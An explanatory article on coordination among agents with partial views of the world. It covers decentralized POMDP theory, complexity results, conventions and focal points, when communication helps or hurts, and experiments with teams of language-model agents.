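# Communication between agents with partial views: when dialogue aligns what they believe and when it harms joint work

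## What is the coordination problem when each agent sees only part of the world?

Agents work under partial observability when each of them sees only part of the state of the world. Such a team can fully share a goal and still fail, because the right move for one member often depends on something that only another has seen, or on what another is about to do. Control theorists and game theorists have studied these teams for decades, and the subject became practical once developers began to run language models as agents in groups. These agents can talk to each other in ordinary sentences. In theory, talking should help them coordinate, given some important assumptions. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, however, teams of language models did worse when they could talk than when they could not.

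One of those experiments, *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, 2026), placed a four-legged robot and a humanoid in different rooms of a simulated house and gave them a joint task, such as putting an apple on the kitchen counter and a book on a shelf. Each robot keeps a record of the furniture and objects it has come across, and its partner cannot see that record. A robot that needs something from outside its own area must either take the time to search for it or learn its location from its partner. Only the humanoid can clean objects, fill them or switch them on, so the other robot often has to find an object and bring it over before the humanoid can finish the job.

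### Missing facts and missing plans

Suppose the apple is in the humanoid's room while the other robot searches the bedrooms for it. The searching robot lacks a fact that the humanoid could supply in one sentence. Now suppose both robots know where the apple is, and both set off to fetch it. Neither knows what the other will do, and a fuller description of the apple would not help. They need a plan, in the loose sense of a shared understanding of who does what.

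A team can lack a shared plan even when there are no facts about the world to learn. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes two agents who each send a 0 or a 1 and score a point if their symbols match. The pair can score every time by always sending 0 or by always sending 1. Suppose one pair is trained until it settles on 0 and another until it settles on 1. A new team made of one agent from each pair never scores, even though both agents are following plans that worked with their original partners.

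Driving conventions have the same structure. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) includes a small test with two copies of GPT-3.5, one trained to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. Both received descriptions of the road scene. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The failure has little to do with GPT-3.5 being an old model even then, since either rule works well when all drivers follow it.

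In most real tasks, agents lack information about both the world and their partner. Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two problems in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, using a simulated house where a robot and a simulated human could not send messages. In one condition, the software merged their records of where objects were whenever the two were in the same room. In another, each could see what the other was doing, such as walking down the hallway or picking up an apple. With Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite choosing the actions, merging object records cut the average task from 4,118 simulator steps to 3,081 and left the success rate almost unchanged, at about 80%. Seeing the partner's actions cut the share of unnecessary rearrangements from 44.3% to 33.0%. The pattern was the same with DeepSeek V3.2.

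So object facts mostly reduced searching, and seeing the partner mostly reduced duplicated work, roughly as the distinction would predict. The two effects are not fully separate, because an agent watching its partner also learned about whatever objects the partner had in view at that moment, and this condition shortened the tasks as well. With object facts alone, the success rate of the weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, fell from 60.9% to 54.3%. Szlatincsán and colleagues suspect that it could not tell which changes in its record the partner had made. Telling the models to predict the partner's next action before choosing their own did not make up for the missing information, and success fell in 15 of 16 comparisons.

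### The standard model of a team

The usual mathematical model of this problem is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, had in mind cases like two robots pushing a box, which can't push while they talk. In the model, the world is in some state that the agents may be unable to see. At each step, all the agents choose their actions at the same time. The state and the actions determine the probability of each possible next state and the reward, which the whole team shares. Each agent then receives its own observation, and the next step begins. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and actions, not on earlier ones.

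In the notation of Bernstein, Amato and colleagues (2009), in *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, a Dec-POMDP is a tuple ⟨I, S, A, T, R, Ω, O⟩:

- I is the finite set of agents.
- S is the set of states, one of which is the starting state.
- A is the set of joint actions, each made up of one action per agent.
- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that joint action a in state s leads to state s′.
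- R(s, a) is the reward, a single number for the team.
- Ω is the set of joint observations, each made up of one observation per agent.
- O(o | a, s′) is the probability that the agents jointly receive observations o after action a has led to s′.

An agent's local history is the sequence of its own observations and actions. Its local policy is a rule that maps each possible local history to an action. A joint policy consists of one local policy for each agent, and the best joint policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. If agents can talk, an agent's local history also includes the messages it has received, and its local policy also determines what it says. Computing the best joint policy is much harder than computing the best policy for a single agent.

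In this model, the facts are in the agents' histories, which differ from agent to agent, and the plan is the joint policy, which a designer can work out in advance for all the agents together. An agent that knows the joint policy knows its partner's rule for choosing actions, but not the history to which the partner will apply it. This lack of facts can leave the agent unsure of its partner's next action even when the plan is perfect.

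Because R is the same for every agent, no agent gains by misleading another. A shared R means the agents have identical preferences, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* distinguishes from symmetric ones. Two agents who each want the same prize for themselves have symmetric preferences and are rivals, while two who win or lose as a team have identical preferences. People rarely have identical preferences, since even teammates care who scores, but a developer who sets several AI agents to work on one task can come much closer to this. Such agents can still make honest mistakes, and they can still suffer coordination failure, meaning a worse joint result than they could have reached by fitting their actions together.

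Sharing a goal does not guarantee that a team will abandon a poor joint choice. In Garrido-Merchán's example, two agents each pick 0 or 1. They get nothing if both pick 0, get a large reward K if both pick 1, and incur a penalty P if they differ. A pair that has settled on 0 can stay there indefinitely, because if either agent switches alone, they incur the penalty.

### World models and beliefs

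An agent's world model is its own record of what exists, where it is and what state it is in. For an ideal Bayesian agent that record takes the form of a belief: a probability b(s) for every state s. After taking action a and observing o, the agent updates by Bayes' rule,

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | a, s′) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s),

and scales the results so that they sum to one. An agent working alone can then throw its history away, because the belief holds everything in the history that bears on the future.

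With two agents this stops working, as a small rescue problem from Garrido-Merchán shows. A victim is behind the left or the right door with equal chance, and two rescuers each get a private signal that is correct 80% of the time. A rescuer whose signal points left believes "left" with probability 0.8. The rescuer can't choose a door from that probability alone, because the score also depends on whether the partner goes through the same door. If the partner follows its own signal, it will go left with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. So the rescuer needs a belief about its partner's history as well as about the doors. The partner also needs a belief about the rescuer's history, and over many steps these beliefs about beliefs grow without limit.

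"World model" and "belief" have looser meanings for a language-model agent. In the household experiments, the world model is a tree of rooms, furniture and objects, without probabilities, which the software writes as text in the model's prompt. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür distinguish what an agent has observed from what it believes, and they count as believed everything it has observed plus everything its partner's messages have mentioned. Without dialogue, the two sets are the same. Because this definition only tracks what has been observed or mentioned, an agent that reads about an apple still "believes" in the apple even if it then ignores it.

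In the other sense, which is closer to the Bayesian one, a belief is the probability that a model states or that its choices imply. Whether these probabilities can be called beliefs depends on the model and on how one asks. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and two open models for the probabilities of related events and checked whether the answers obeyed the basic laws of probability. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, the answers broke the laws in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and law. When they asked the questions in a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Updating on evidence depended on step-by-step reasoning. Models without it soon drifted far from the correct Bayesian answer, while newer models with it came close on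 problems that have an exact solution.

Stated beliefs must also match behaviour if partners are to rely on them. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on simplified medical diagnoses and found that reported probabilities leave out some of what the decisions reveal, though not much in the strongest models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) put 16 differently worded questions about the same unknown to each of several models. For the most capable models, a single inferred degree of belief predicted the answers well. But when Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reasoned about the same case several times, roughly half of the variation in their stated probabilities came from which chain of reasoning they happened to produce. Two agents that run on the same model may therefore disagree even when they have seen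 the same information.

### The two-coin task

The smallest problem in which agents must share what they see has two agents and two fair coins. Each agent sees one coin and must then say "match" or "differ". The team gets a reward of 1 if both are right and 0 otherwise. This is a Dec-POMDP with four states (one for each way the coins can fall), two actions per agent, and a single step.

If the agents cannot talk, an agent that sees heads knows only that the other coin is heads with probability one half, so "match" and "differ" are each right half the time. The same holds if it sees tails. Each agent is therefore right exactly half the time, whatever rule it follows, and the team can succeed at most half the time because it needs both agents to be right. Random numbers agreed on beforehand do not help, because they are independent of the coins.

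Acín, Almeida and colleagues (2012), in *Guess your neighbour's input*, reach the same limit with a game in which each player receives a bit and must guess a neighbour's. With two players, this is equivalent to the coin task, because an agent that knows its own coin and says whether the coins match has in effect named the other coin. They prove that a team that does not communicate can win on at most one combination of inputs and its opposite, for instance heads-heads and tails-tails. With two fair coins, each combination has probability ¼, so the team wins at most ½ of the time. Sharing entangled quantum particles does not raise this limit.

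No plan lets the agents succeed more than half the time, and they need a plan to do even that well. If both always say "match", they succeed whenever the coins match, which is half the time. If each guesses at random, they succeed a quarter of the time. If one always says "match" while the other always says "differ", they never succeed.

If each agent sends the other one bit that truthfully reports its coin, both can compare the coins and be right every time. A bit in only one direction doesn't help the team, because the receiver now knows the answer but the sender is still right only half the time, and the team needs both to be right. The agents must also agree on what the bits mean. If each takes the other's "1" for tails when it stood for heads, both will be wrong every time, which is worse than if they hadn't communicated.

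Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, describe a commercial version of this problem. One agent knows which of two equally likely connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. Each can correctly report a 50% chance that the order is right, but they learn nothing from exchanging these reports. If they instead tell each other which connector was ordered and which arrived, both know whether the order is right.

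### Silent, talking and centralised teams

Experiments on communication compare up to three arrangements. The silent baseline is a team of agents with no message channel, and the talking team is the same agents on the same task with the channel. The centralised baseline is one decision-maker that receives all the agents' observations and chooses for everybody. In the two-coin task, the best possible success rates are ½, 1 and 1, respectively.

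Comparing the talking team with the silent baseline shows whether the channel helps these agents on this task. Comparing the silent and centralised baselines shows whether sharing information could improve performance at all. Comparing the talking team with the centralised baseline shows how much performance is still lost to split information after the agents have talked. A team can beat its silent baseline and still fall far short of the centralised one. If talking doesn't help a team, the silent baseline may already perform as well as the centralised one.

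In the rescuer example, the room for gain from talking depends on the penalty for splitting up. A good entry scores 10 and a bad one −10, and a planner who sees both signals averages 6.0. If the penalty is 2 points, the best silent plan is for each rescuer to follow its own signal, which averages 5.36, so talk could add at most 0.64. If the penalty is 20, following the signals averages −0.4, and the best silent plan is to ignore them and always use the same agreed door, which averages 0. Talk could then add up to 6.0, although the signals are just as accurate as before.

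Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026), in *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, computed such values for standard test problems. They point out that the silent and centralised teams face the same underlying model and differ only in what their histories contain and what their policies can use as input. They also computed values for an intermediate case, in which agents pool their observations only in certain states or after certain actions.

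| Problem and number of steps | Silent | Pooling at times | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger (10) | 15.18 | 34.72 | 60.51 |
| Firefighting (5) | −7.07 | −7.07 | −6.98 |
| Box pushing (4) | 98.59 | 99.56 | 99.56 |
| Medical evacuation (7) | 3.27 | 6.36 | 6.62 |

In the Tiger problem, where two agents listen at two doors and must avoid the one with a tiger behind it, the centralised team earns about four times as much as the silent team. In the firefighting problem, even perfect pooling of information would hardly change the result, so testing a message channel there would reveal very little about the channel.

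These figures assume that agents play the best possible policy, which language models do not. A single language model given all the private evidence is therefore not an upper bound on the team's performance, because it may mishandle that evidence. Chu and Shen deal with this by scoring both such a centralised baseline and the communicating team against the exact Bayesian answer. When the fully informed model gets that answer wrong, missing evidence cannot be the reason.

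## What can agents achieve without communicating?

People sometimes say that coordination without communication is provably hard. This can mean three different things:

- A silent team may have a lower best possible score than a team that can talk.
- Identical agents with no agreed convention may be unable to break a tie.
- Computing the best joint policy for a silent team may take an impractical amount of time.

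A task can have any one of these problems without the others. In the two-coin task, for example, silence halves the best possible success rate, but the best silent plan is easy to find.

### The best possible score

A silent team can never beat the best centralised decision-maker, because that decision-maker could always copy the silent team's policy and ignore the extra information. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) proves that Q* ≤ Q_BG ≤ Q_POMDP ≤ Q_MDP. Q* is the value of the best silent policy. Q_BG, Q_POMDP and Q_MDP are the values the team could reach if its members shared their observations one step late, shared them at once, or saw the full state, respectively. The gaps can be large, as in the Tiger problem, or close to zero, as in the firefighting problem.

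### Ties between identical agents

Suppose two robots stand in front of two boxes, and they succeed only if they take different ones. Both robots can see everything, so they lack no facts. But they run the same program and nothing distinguishes their positions, so they follow the same rule. If the rule is "take the left box", they fail every time. The best they can do is to choose at random. If each robot takes the left box with probability p, the chance that the first goes left and the second goes right is p(1 − p). The reverse is equally likely, so they succeed with probability

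2p(1 − p) = ½ − 2(p − ½)²,

which is at most ½. If they have agreed that robot 1 takes the left box and robot 2 the right, they always succeed.

The best silent joint policy scores 1, because a joint policy can give each agent a different rule. But neither robot knows whether it is "robot 1", so neither can tell which rule to follow. Serial numbers would solve this, as would starting nearer to different boxes. A coin toss that both can see would not help, because they would respond to it in the same way.

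Shared randomness can help when agents need to match. In a 2009 example by Bernstein and colleagues, two agents with no memory each choose A or B without knowing which of two states they are in. In each state, one matching pair of choices earns R and any other pair loses R. The agents lose R/2 per step on average if they choose independently at random, but break even if both follow the same coin flip. Agents with enough memory can do equally well without the coin.

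Repetition also helps if the robots can see that they have clashed and try again. Each round has a one in two chance of breaking the tie, so the chance that they are still stuck after five rounds is 1 in 32. Once they have taken different boxes, each can repeat its last choice. Haller and Crawford (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, analysed repeated games of this kind, in which players with identical preferences use precedents to coordinate and then stay coordinated.

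Ties matter for language models because developers often run several copies of the same one. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested language models on the dining philosophers problem, in which five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each agent needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, nobody can eat, which is called deadlock. When the agents moved simultaneously and could not send messages, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of runs, Claude Opus 4.5 in 55%, Grok 4.1 in 70%, Llama 4 Maverick in 77% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%. Agents that acted at random deadlocked in only 13%. With 20 or 30 runs per model, the difference between GPT-5.2 and random play could be due to chance.

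Gemini 2.5 Flash did not deadlock in any of 20 runs when the prompt set a convention that even-numbered agents reach right first and odd-numbered agents reach left first. Telling the agents to wait a turn or two at random also eliminated deadlock, but they ate less than half as often as under the convention. Even a prompt to think about what the others would do cut deadlock to 5%. Similar advice did not help in the household experiments of Szlatincsán and colleagues, perhaps because those agents also lacked facts that they could not work out by reasoning.

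Taking turns also breaks the tie, since each agent can see what the previous one did. GPT-5.2, Gemini and Llama never deadlocked under this rule. Claude Opus 4.5 still got stuck in 60% of runs, largely because its copies kept waiting until time ran out. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may handle the forks better without a hint. But two indistinguishable robots can't have more than a ½ chance of succeeding in a single attempt at the box task, however intelligent they are.

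### The cost of finding the best plan

The claim with a famous proof concerns computing the best joint policy. The number of possible policies grows extremely fast with the number of steps. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions at each step and then receives one of two observations. Over five steps, its policy must name an action for each of 31 possible observation histories, counting the empty one at the start. That gives about two billion policies for one agent and 4.6 × 10¹⁸ joint policies for two.

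A large number of options does not by itself make a problem hard, since there may be a shortcut. Complexity theorists therefore sort problems into classes by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the length of the problem's description. Three classes matter here:

- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of that length.
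- PSPACE contains those it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, though possibly in exponential time.
- NEXP contains those where it could confirm a "yes" answer in exponential time if someone handed it a correct solution, which may itself be exponentially long.

The planning problem is to decide whether some policy earns an expected total reward of at least K within a fixed number of steps. A problem is complete for a complexity class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces efficiently to it, so it is among the hardest problems in the class. The planning problem is P-complete for one agent that sees the full state and PSPACE-complete for one agent with partial observability. In 2000, Bernstein and colleagues proved that it is NEXP-complete for two or more agents with separate observations, provided that the number of steps is smaller than the number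 of states.

Showing that the problem belongs to NEXP is the easier half of the proof. A joint policy is at most exponentially long, and a computer can calculate its expected reward in exponential time. The proof that the problem is as hard as anything in NEXP starts from a tiling problem already known to be NEXP-complete. The tiling problem specifies an n × n board, a set of tile types, and which types may sit side by side or one above the other. The question is whether tiles can fill the whole board under these rules, with a particular type in the top-left corner. Because n is written in binary, eleven digits are enough to describe a board with 1,024 squares on each side, or over a million in total.

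Bernstein and colleagues turned any such puzzle into a task for two silent agents:

1. The environment picks two squares at random, one binary digit at a time.
2. One agent sees only the digits of the first square, and the other sees only those of the second.
3. Each agent names a tile type for its own square.
4. The environment checks the two answers against each other. The team gets 0 if they pass and −1 if they fail.

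There are four checks:

- If the two squares are the same, the tiles must be of the same type.
- If the first square is the top-left corner, its tile must be the required type.
- If the second square is immediately to the right of the first, the two types must be allowed side by side.
- If the second square is directly below the first, the two types must be allowed one above the other.

If none of these conditions applies, any answers pass. As the digits arrive, the environment tracks only whether the squares are equal or adjacent and whether the first is the corner, without storing the squares themselves. The description of the task therefore stays short even when the board is enormous.

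An agent does not know in advance which square it will get, so its policy must name a tile for every square, which makes the policy a complete tiling. It also doesn't know its partner's square, so it can't tailor its answer to a particular check. Every pair of squares has some chance of coming up, and a team that would fail on even one pair has a negative expected reward. To score 0, the agents must therefore use the same tiling to pass the first check, and that tiling must be legal to pass the other three. A silent team can score 0 if and only if the puzzle has a solution, so a fast planning method would also solve every tiling puzzle quickly.

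A single decision-maker that saw both squares would have a much easier job. It could pick any two tiles that pass the check for that pair, and it could give the same square a different tile next time. The agents have to commit to one tiling only because neither can see the other's square.

In this construction, neither agent knows how the two squares are related, so part of the state is hidden from the whole team. The 2000 paper left open whether planning for two agents is still this hard when their observations together reveal the full state. In the 2002 journal version, Bernstein and colleagues proved that it is. In their new construction, the agents name their tiles first and then repeat the digits of their squares to the environment, which only then computes how the squares are related. To catch false reports, the environment stores one digit from each agent's square without telling that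 agent which one.

### What the hardness result does not show

The theorem concerns worst-case planning time and does not imply that silent agents perform badly. In the tiling task, two agents who start with a legal tiling get a perfect score without communicating. Small mistakes may also lower the score very little. On the 1,024 × 1,024 board, a shared tiling whose only flaw is one illegal side-by-side pair fails for one of about 1.1 trillion equally likely draws. For some families of tasks, however, finding a policy guaranteed to be close to optimal is also NEXP-hard.

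P and NEXP are known to be different, so no algorithm can solve every such planning problem in polynomial time. If NEXP is also larger than the class of problems solvable in exponential time, as most theorists believe, the worst cases take more than exponential time. Many tasks are still easy, including the coins and the boxes, and researchers can compute exact silent policies for small test problems. But running time can become a problem even for small tasks. In a small cooking game from *Who Needs to Know?* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2023), an established method for finding all the policies that could be a best response to some partner took more than 30 minutes once the task was longer than two steps.

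The theorem also doesn't explain why teams of language models fail, since they don't try to compute the best joint policy. The deadlocked philosophers failed at a task whose solution fits in one sentence. In theory, free communication removes the extra planning difficulty by reducing the team's problem to that of a single agent with partial observability, but that doesn't mean it would help a team of language models play better.

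### Conventions

Silent agents can do well if they already share a convention. When one designer plans for the whole team, the joint policy provides that convention. Agents from different designers or training runs may have learned incompatible conventions, like the pairs that settled on 0 and on 1 in Garrido-Merchán's example. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of working with such a partner without having practiced together.

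*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) gives an example with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever and get paid only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. A pair trained together can settle on any lever that pays 1, but two strangers choosing among those nine have a 1/9 chance of matching, so their expected payment is 0.11. The lever that pays 0.9 is a much better choice for them because both can identify it. The paper proposes a training method called other-play, which randomly relabels equivalent parts of the environment for each agent so that the agents can't build a convention on arbitrary labels.

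This works less well when no option stands out. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) points out that players cannot agree on one of several equal, unlabeled levers. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) therefore has agents coordinate around whatever both are attending to, which can single out one option even when the options are otherwise alike.

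People often solve such problems with focal points, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for choices that stand out to everyone. When asked to pick the same number between 1 and 100 as a stranger, many choose 1, 50 or 100. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to groups of about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. In the main comparison, of seven open models, the models' choices matched about as often as people's on the Amsterdam questions. People did clearly better on the Nottingham questions, because the obvious answer often depended on culture while the models favoured options in the middle. Asking the models for the answer most culturally relevant to humans closed the gap.

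More reasoning did not help. When it reasoned longer, GPT-oss-120B often produced an elaborate argument and then chose the first option on the list, even though the order had been shuffled. Models from the same family matched each other more often, which helps when agents must make the same choice. In the box task, this tendency would lead both agents to the same box.

To divide work, agents need a focal point that gives them different roles, and distance can provide one. In another game, Aharon and colleagues placed two players and several disks on a board and had each player say, without consulting the other, who should get each disk. If they agreed, the chosen player received the disk's value, and if they disagreed, both lost a fifth of it. GPT-oss-120B, playing against recorded human choices, did about as well as a fixed rule that gives each disk to the nearest player. The players' interests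 were partly opposed, so a team with a shared reward should find it easier to divide the work.

### Reading a partner's actions

Agents who can see each other may not need to agree on much in advance. Lauffer and colleagues worked out exactly how much an agent needs to know about its partner's policy. They treat two partner policies as equivalent if the same responses are best against both. For example, a driver needs to know which side of the road others use, but not where they are going. The number of groups of equivalent policies is the number of situations an agent must be able to tell apart.

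They applied this to tiny kitchens from the video game Overcooked. In one kitchen, two cooks must put an onion into a pot exactly one step after a tomato. When the cooks can see each other, there are two groups, depending on who brings which vegetable. Each cook can wait to see what the other picks up, then take the remaining vegetable. When the pot blocks their view, there are six groups, because the cooks must also settle in advance at which of three possible steps the tomato goes in.

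In another kitchen, the cooks walk around a central counter and must get out of each other's way. Lauffer and colleagues found only one group here. An agent that can see its partner needs no agreement about routes and no prior knowledge of the partner's policy, as long as the partner also plays sensibly. Prior agreement matters mainly when agents must commit at the same time to plans that may conflict, as the philosophers did with their forks.

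An agent can also inform its partner through its actions. *Learning to Coordinate without Communication under Incomplete Information* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studies a maze game in which a seeker and a helper take turns moving a single token towards a treasure. Only the seeker knows where the treasure is, and each player faces different walls, so sometimes only the helper can make the next move. The seeker cannot ask for that move in words, so it makes a short detour whose shape indicates a direction. The helper removes the shortest path from the moves it has seen and compares the rest with four learned patterns, one for each direction.

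They tested this on ten new mazes of 9 × 9 squares and ten of 12 × 12, with five treasure positions in each and 100 trials per position. When the helper read the detours instead of guessing, the success rate rose by 61.5% in the smaller mazes and 72.8% in the larger ones. The resulting rate was within 4–7% of that of a team whose seeker could state the move it wanted, a difference small enough to be chance. The silent team needed more steps because its signals were moves.

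The helper had learned this code before the game from 100 recorded routes, with the seeker confirming whether each guess was right. The result therefore shows how well actions can carry messages once agents share a code, but not that agents new to each other would invent one.

Misread signals also made the seeker's world model less accurate. Whenever the helper failed to make the requested move, the seeker assumed that a wall had blocked it and planned around that wall afterwards. With a guessing helper, 32% of the walls in the seeker's memory were wrong in the smaller mazes and 44% in the larger ones. Chen and colleagues found that these figures fell to 14% and 17% with a helper that could read the detours.

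## What does communication guarantee, and when is a message worth its cost?

Giving a silent team a free message channel cannot lower the best score it could reach, because the agents can always ignore the channel. In *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) proved the stronger result that no way of communicating is better than telling everyone everything when messages are free. They also worked out how much easier free messages make planning, and compared several rules for deciding when to speak if each message has a cost.

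### Sharing every observation

Their model is a Dec-POMDP with messages added. At each step, the agents first receive their observations and choose what to send, then read each other's messages and choose their actions. A message changes what the receivers know but has no direct effect on the world. The team's reward is the sum of a reward for what happens in the world and a reward for the messages, and the message reward is never positive. Communication is free when the message reward is always zero.

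Suppose each agent can put its whole observation into a message. Now take any other way of communicating, such as silence, summaries or even lies, together with the best actions to go with it. Pynadath and Tambe show that a team that shares everything can earn the same expected reward by imitation:

1. Each agent knows every observation that anyone on the team has made.
2. Each agent also knows the old rule that turned observations into messages, so it can work out which messages that rule would have produced.
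3. From these it can reconstruct what it would have known under the old rule.
4. It then takes the action that the old policy prescribes for an agent with only that knowledge.

The two teams behave identically, so they earn the same reward. The best policy for a team that shares everything must be at least as good as this imitation.

For example, a robot might call for help only after it has failed twice to open a door. A partner that hears the result of every attempt can count the failures itself and arrive when it would have if called. It can also do things that the two-failure rule did not allow, such as coming after the first failure if it is nearby.

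The theorem guarantees only that sharing everything is at least as good as not doing so. Sharing everything doubles the best success rate in the two-coin task, but it would barely change the result in the firefighting problem.

### Planning for the whole team at once

Agents that share every observation all have the same history, so the team's problem becomes that of a single planner with partial observability. The planner's observation is the joint observation, and its action is the joint action. No agent has to give orders, because each runs the same calculation on the same history, finds the same joint action and carries out its own part.

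In the rescue problem, if both rescuers' signals point left, each rescuer can calculate that the victim is behind the left door with probability 0.64/0.68, or about 94%. If their signals conflict, the two doors are equally likely, and the rescuers need a tie-breaking rule, such as "go left". With that rule, they do as well as a planner who sees both signals.

The table gives Pynadath and Tambe's results on how hard it is to find the best policy. Each entry is the complexity class for which the planning problem is complete. The new class, NP, contains problems where a computer can confirm a "yes" answer in polynomial time when given a correct solution.

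| Messages | Each agent sees the full state | Only the combined observations reveal the full state | Even the combined observations leave something hidden | Nobody observes anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | P | NEXP | NEXP | NP |
| At any price | P | NEXP | NEXP | NP |
| Free | P | P | PSPACE | NP |

Free messages help with planning only in the two middle columns, where agents have something to tell each other. If every agent sees the full state, each already knows what its partner sees and can work out its partner's action from the joint policy. If no agent observes anything, the agents have nothing to report.

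The first column depends on the agents having a joint policy that gives each a role. Agents without assigned roles, such as the two identical robots in front of two boxes, can still benefit from talking. Each robot could announce a random number, and the one with the higher number would take the left box.

When messages have a cost, the problem is again as hard as it is without communication. The cost can be so high that the best team sends no messages, so every problem without communication, including the tiling puzzles used in the original hardness proof, is a special case of the problem with costly messages. This too is a worst-case result.

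Removing all of a team's sensors would make planning easier, moving the problem from NEXP to NP, but the team would usually score worse. Even the problems marked P can take too long to solve in practice, because the solving time grows with the number of states. A house with 20 objects, each in any of 30 places, has about 3 × 10²⁹ states.

### What the guarantee assumes

When all the theorem's conditions hold, a team does at least as well on average with a free channel as without one. If a real team does worse on average with the channel, at least one condition has failed.

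| Condition | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The agents have the same model of the task and of each other's policies, and this is common knowledge | They draw different conclusions from the same report, or cannot predict what a partner will do with it |
| A message can carry a whole observation | The sender leaves out the detail that matters |
| Messages arrive at once | The receiver acts on a report that is out of date |
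| Messages are correct on arrival | The receiver acts on a false report, or the agents end up with different histories |
| Agents remember everything they have seen and heard | An agent acts as if it had never received a report |
| Messages cost nothing | Talking uses up more time or money than it saves |
| Agents make the best possible use of what they hear | More information leads to worse actions |

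The last condition is easy to overlook because the theorem compares the best policies and does not guarantee that agents will find them. Suppose the two rescuers tell each other their signals and lose 20 points if they split up. If they use the tie-breaking rule, they average 6.0. If each picks a door at random when the signals conflict, they average 2.8. If each trusts its own signal when they conflict, they always split up then and average −0.4. If they don't talk and always use the same agreed door, they average 0, so rescuers who truthfully exchange all their information, with no penalty for communicating, can still do worse than a silent team.

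Current systems also often break the conditions on what agents give up to send a message and how long it takes to arrive. In *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026), language-model agents must give up a physical action to send a message, which arrives one step later. By then the partner may have set off in the wrong direction.

Al-Husseini and colleagues point out that earlier models of delayed, noisy or intermittent messages treat the channel as separate from the rest of the world, so nothing the agents do affects their ability to communicate. In their own model, the agents' actions can affect it. For example, an aircraft that flies into a jammed area may lose contact, so a good plan has to consider where the agents will still be able to communicate.

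### What talking cannot reveal

Even perfect communication gives each agent only what the team as a whole has observed. If the two agents in the coin task had to name the face of a third coin that neither could see, talking would not raise their chance of being right above one half.

Heng (2026) proves the general version in *Global Coherence*. Suppose agents start with their own views of the world and then exchange messages without observing anything new. The first messages depend only on those views, and later messages depend only on the views and the earlier messages, so the whole conversation depends only on the views. If two possible worlds give the team exactly the same views, the conversation and the final action will be the same in both. Adding agents, roles or rounds of discussion does not change this.

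If k worlds look the same to the team and each requires a different action, no team can guarantee a success rate above 1/k in all of them, even by guessing. The agents may do better on average if they know that some worlds are more likely than others.

Heng tested this with OpenAI's gpt-6-sol on 40 tasks. In each, three teams had made, reverted and reapplied changes to a shared setting, and the model had to work out from a log of 60 events which version was current. With the full log, it was right every time. Heng then hid the last event, which left three equally plausible answers, so guessing would get about 13 of 40 right. The model scored between 12 and 17 at three levels of reasoning effort, and 13 when it worked as a planner and a verifier. A majority vote over five answers got 13 of 39. Giving the model one sentence that named the current version brought the score back to 40, as did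 giving it a tool that could read the hidden event.

The theorem already ruled out reliable success with the event hidden. The experiment also shows that the model had no other difficulty with these tasks, since supplying the one missing fact restored a perfect score. When it couldn't know the answer, gpt-6-sol's stated confidence fell from 1.0 to between 0.35 and 0.45, close to its true one-in-three chance of being right. In a companion study that Heng reports, Claude Haiku 5.5 usually assumed that the hidden event had changed nothing. It got at most 6 of 80 right, while guessing would have got about 27.

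The experiment's planner and verifier saw the same incomplete log, so the result does not apply to agents who hold different parts of the answer. If the team's combined observations contain the answer, Heng's limit does not apply, and a failure must come from how the agents communicate or reason.

### When messages have a price

When messages have a cost, a team must decide when to communicate as well as how to act. Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, asked what such a team should say. In their model, whenever either agent starts an exchange, both report and the team incurs a single cost. They prove that if the agents' combined observations reveal the full state and every message costs the same, no language is better than reporting observations. From the latest observations, both agents then know the current state, which is all that matters for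 the future, and sending less information would not lower the cost.

The result fails if shorter messages carry a smaller penalty. Two robots trying to meet might then do better to send one coordinate instead of two, or just their distance from a landmark. Goldman and Zilberstein also mention commitments, instructions and feedback. These might make a good policy easier to find, but under the two conditions they cannot do better than reporting observations. This is partly because the agents already know the joint policy, so a promise to follow it adds no information. If an agent did not know its partner's policy, a promise could give it information that the partner's observations could not.

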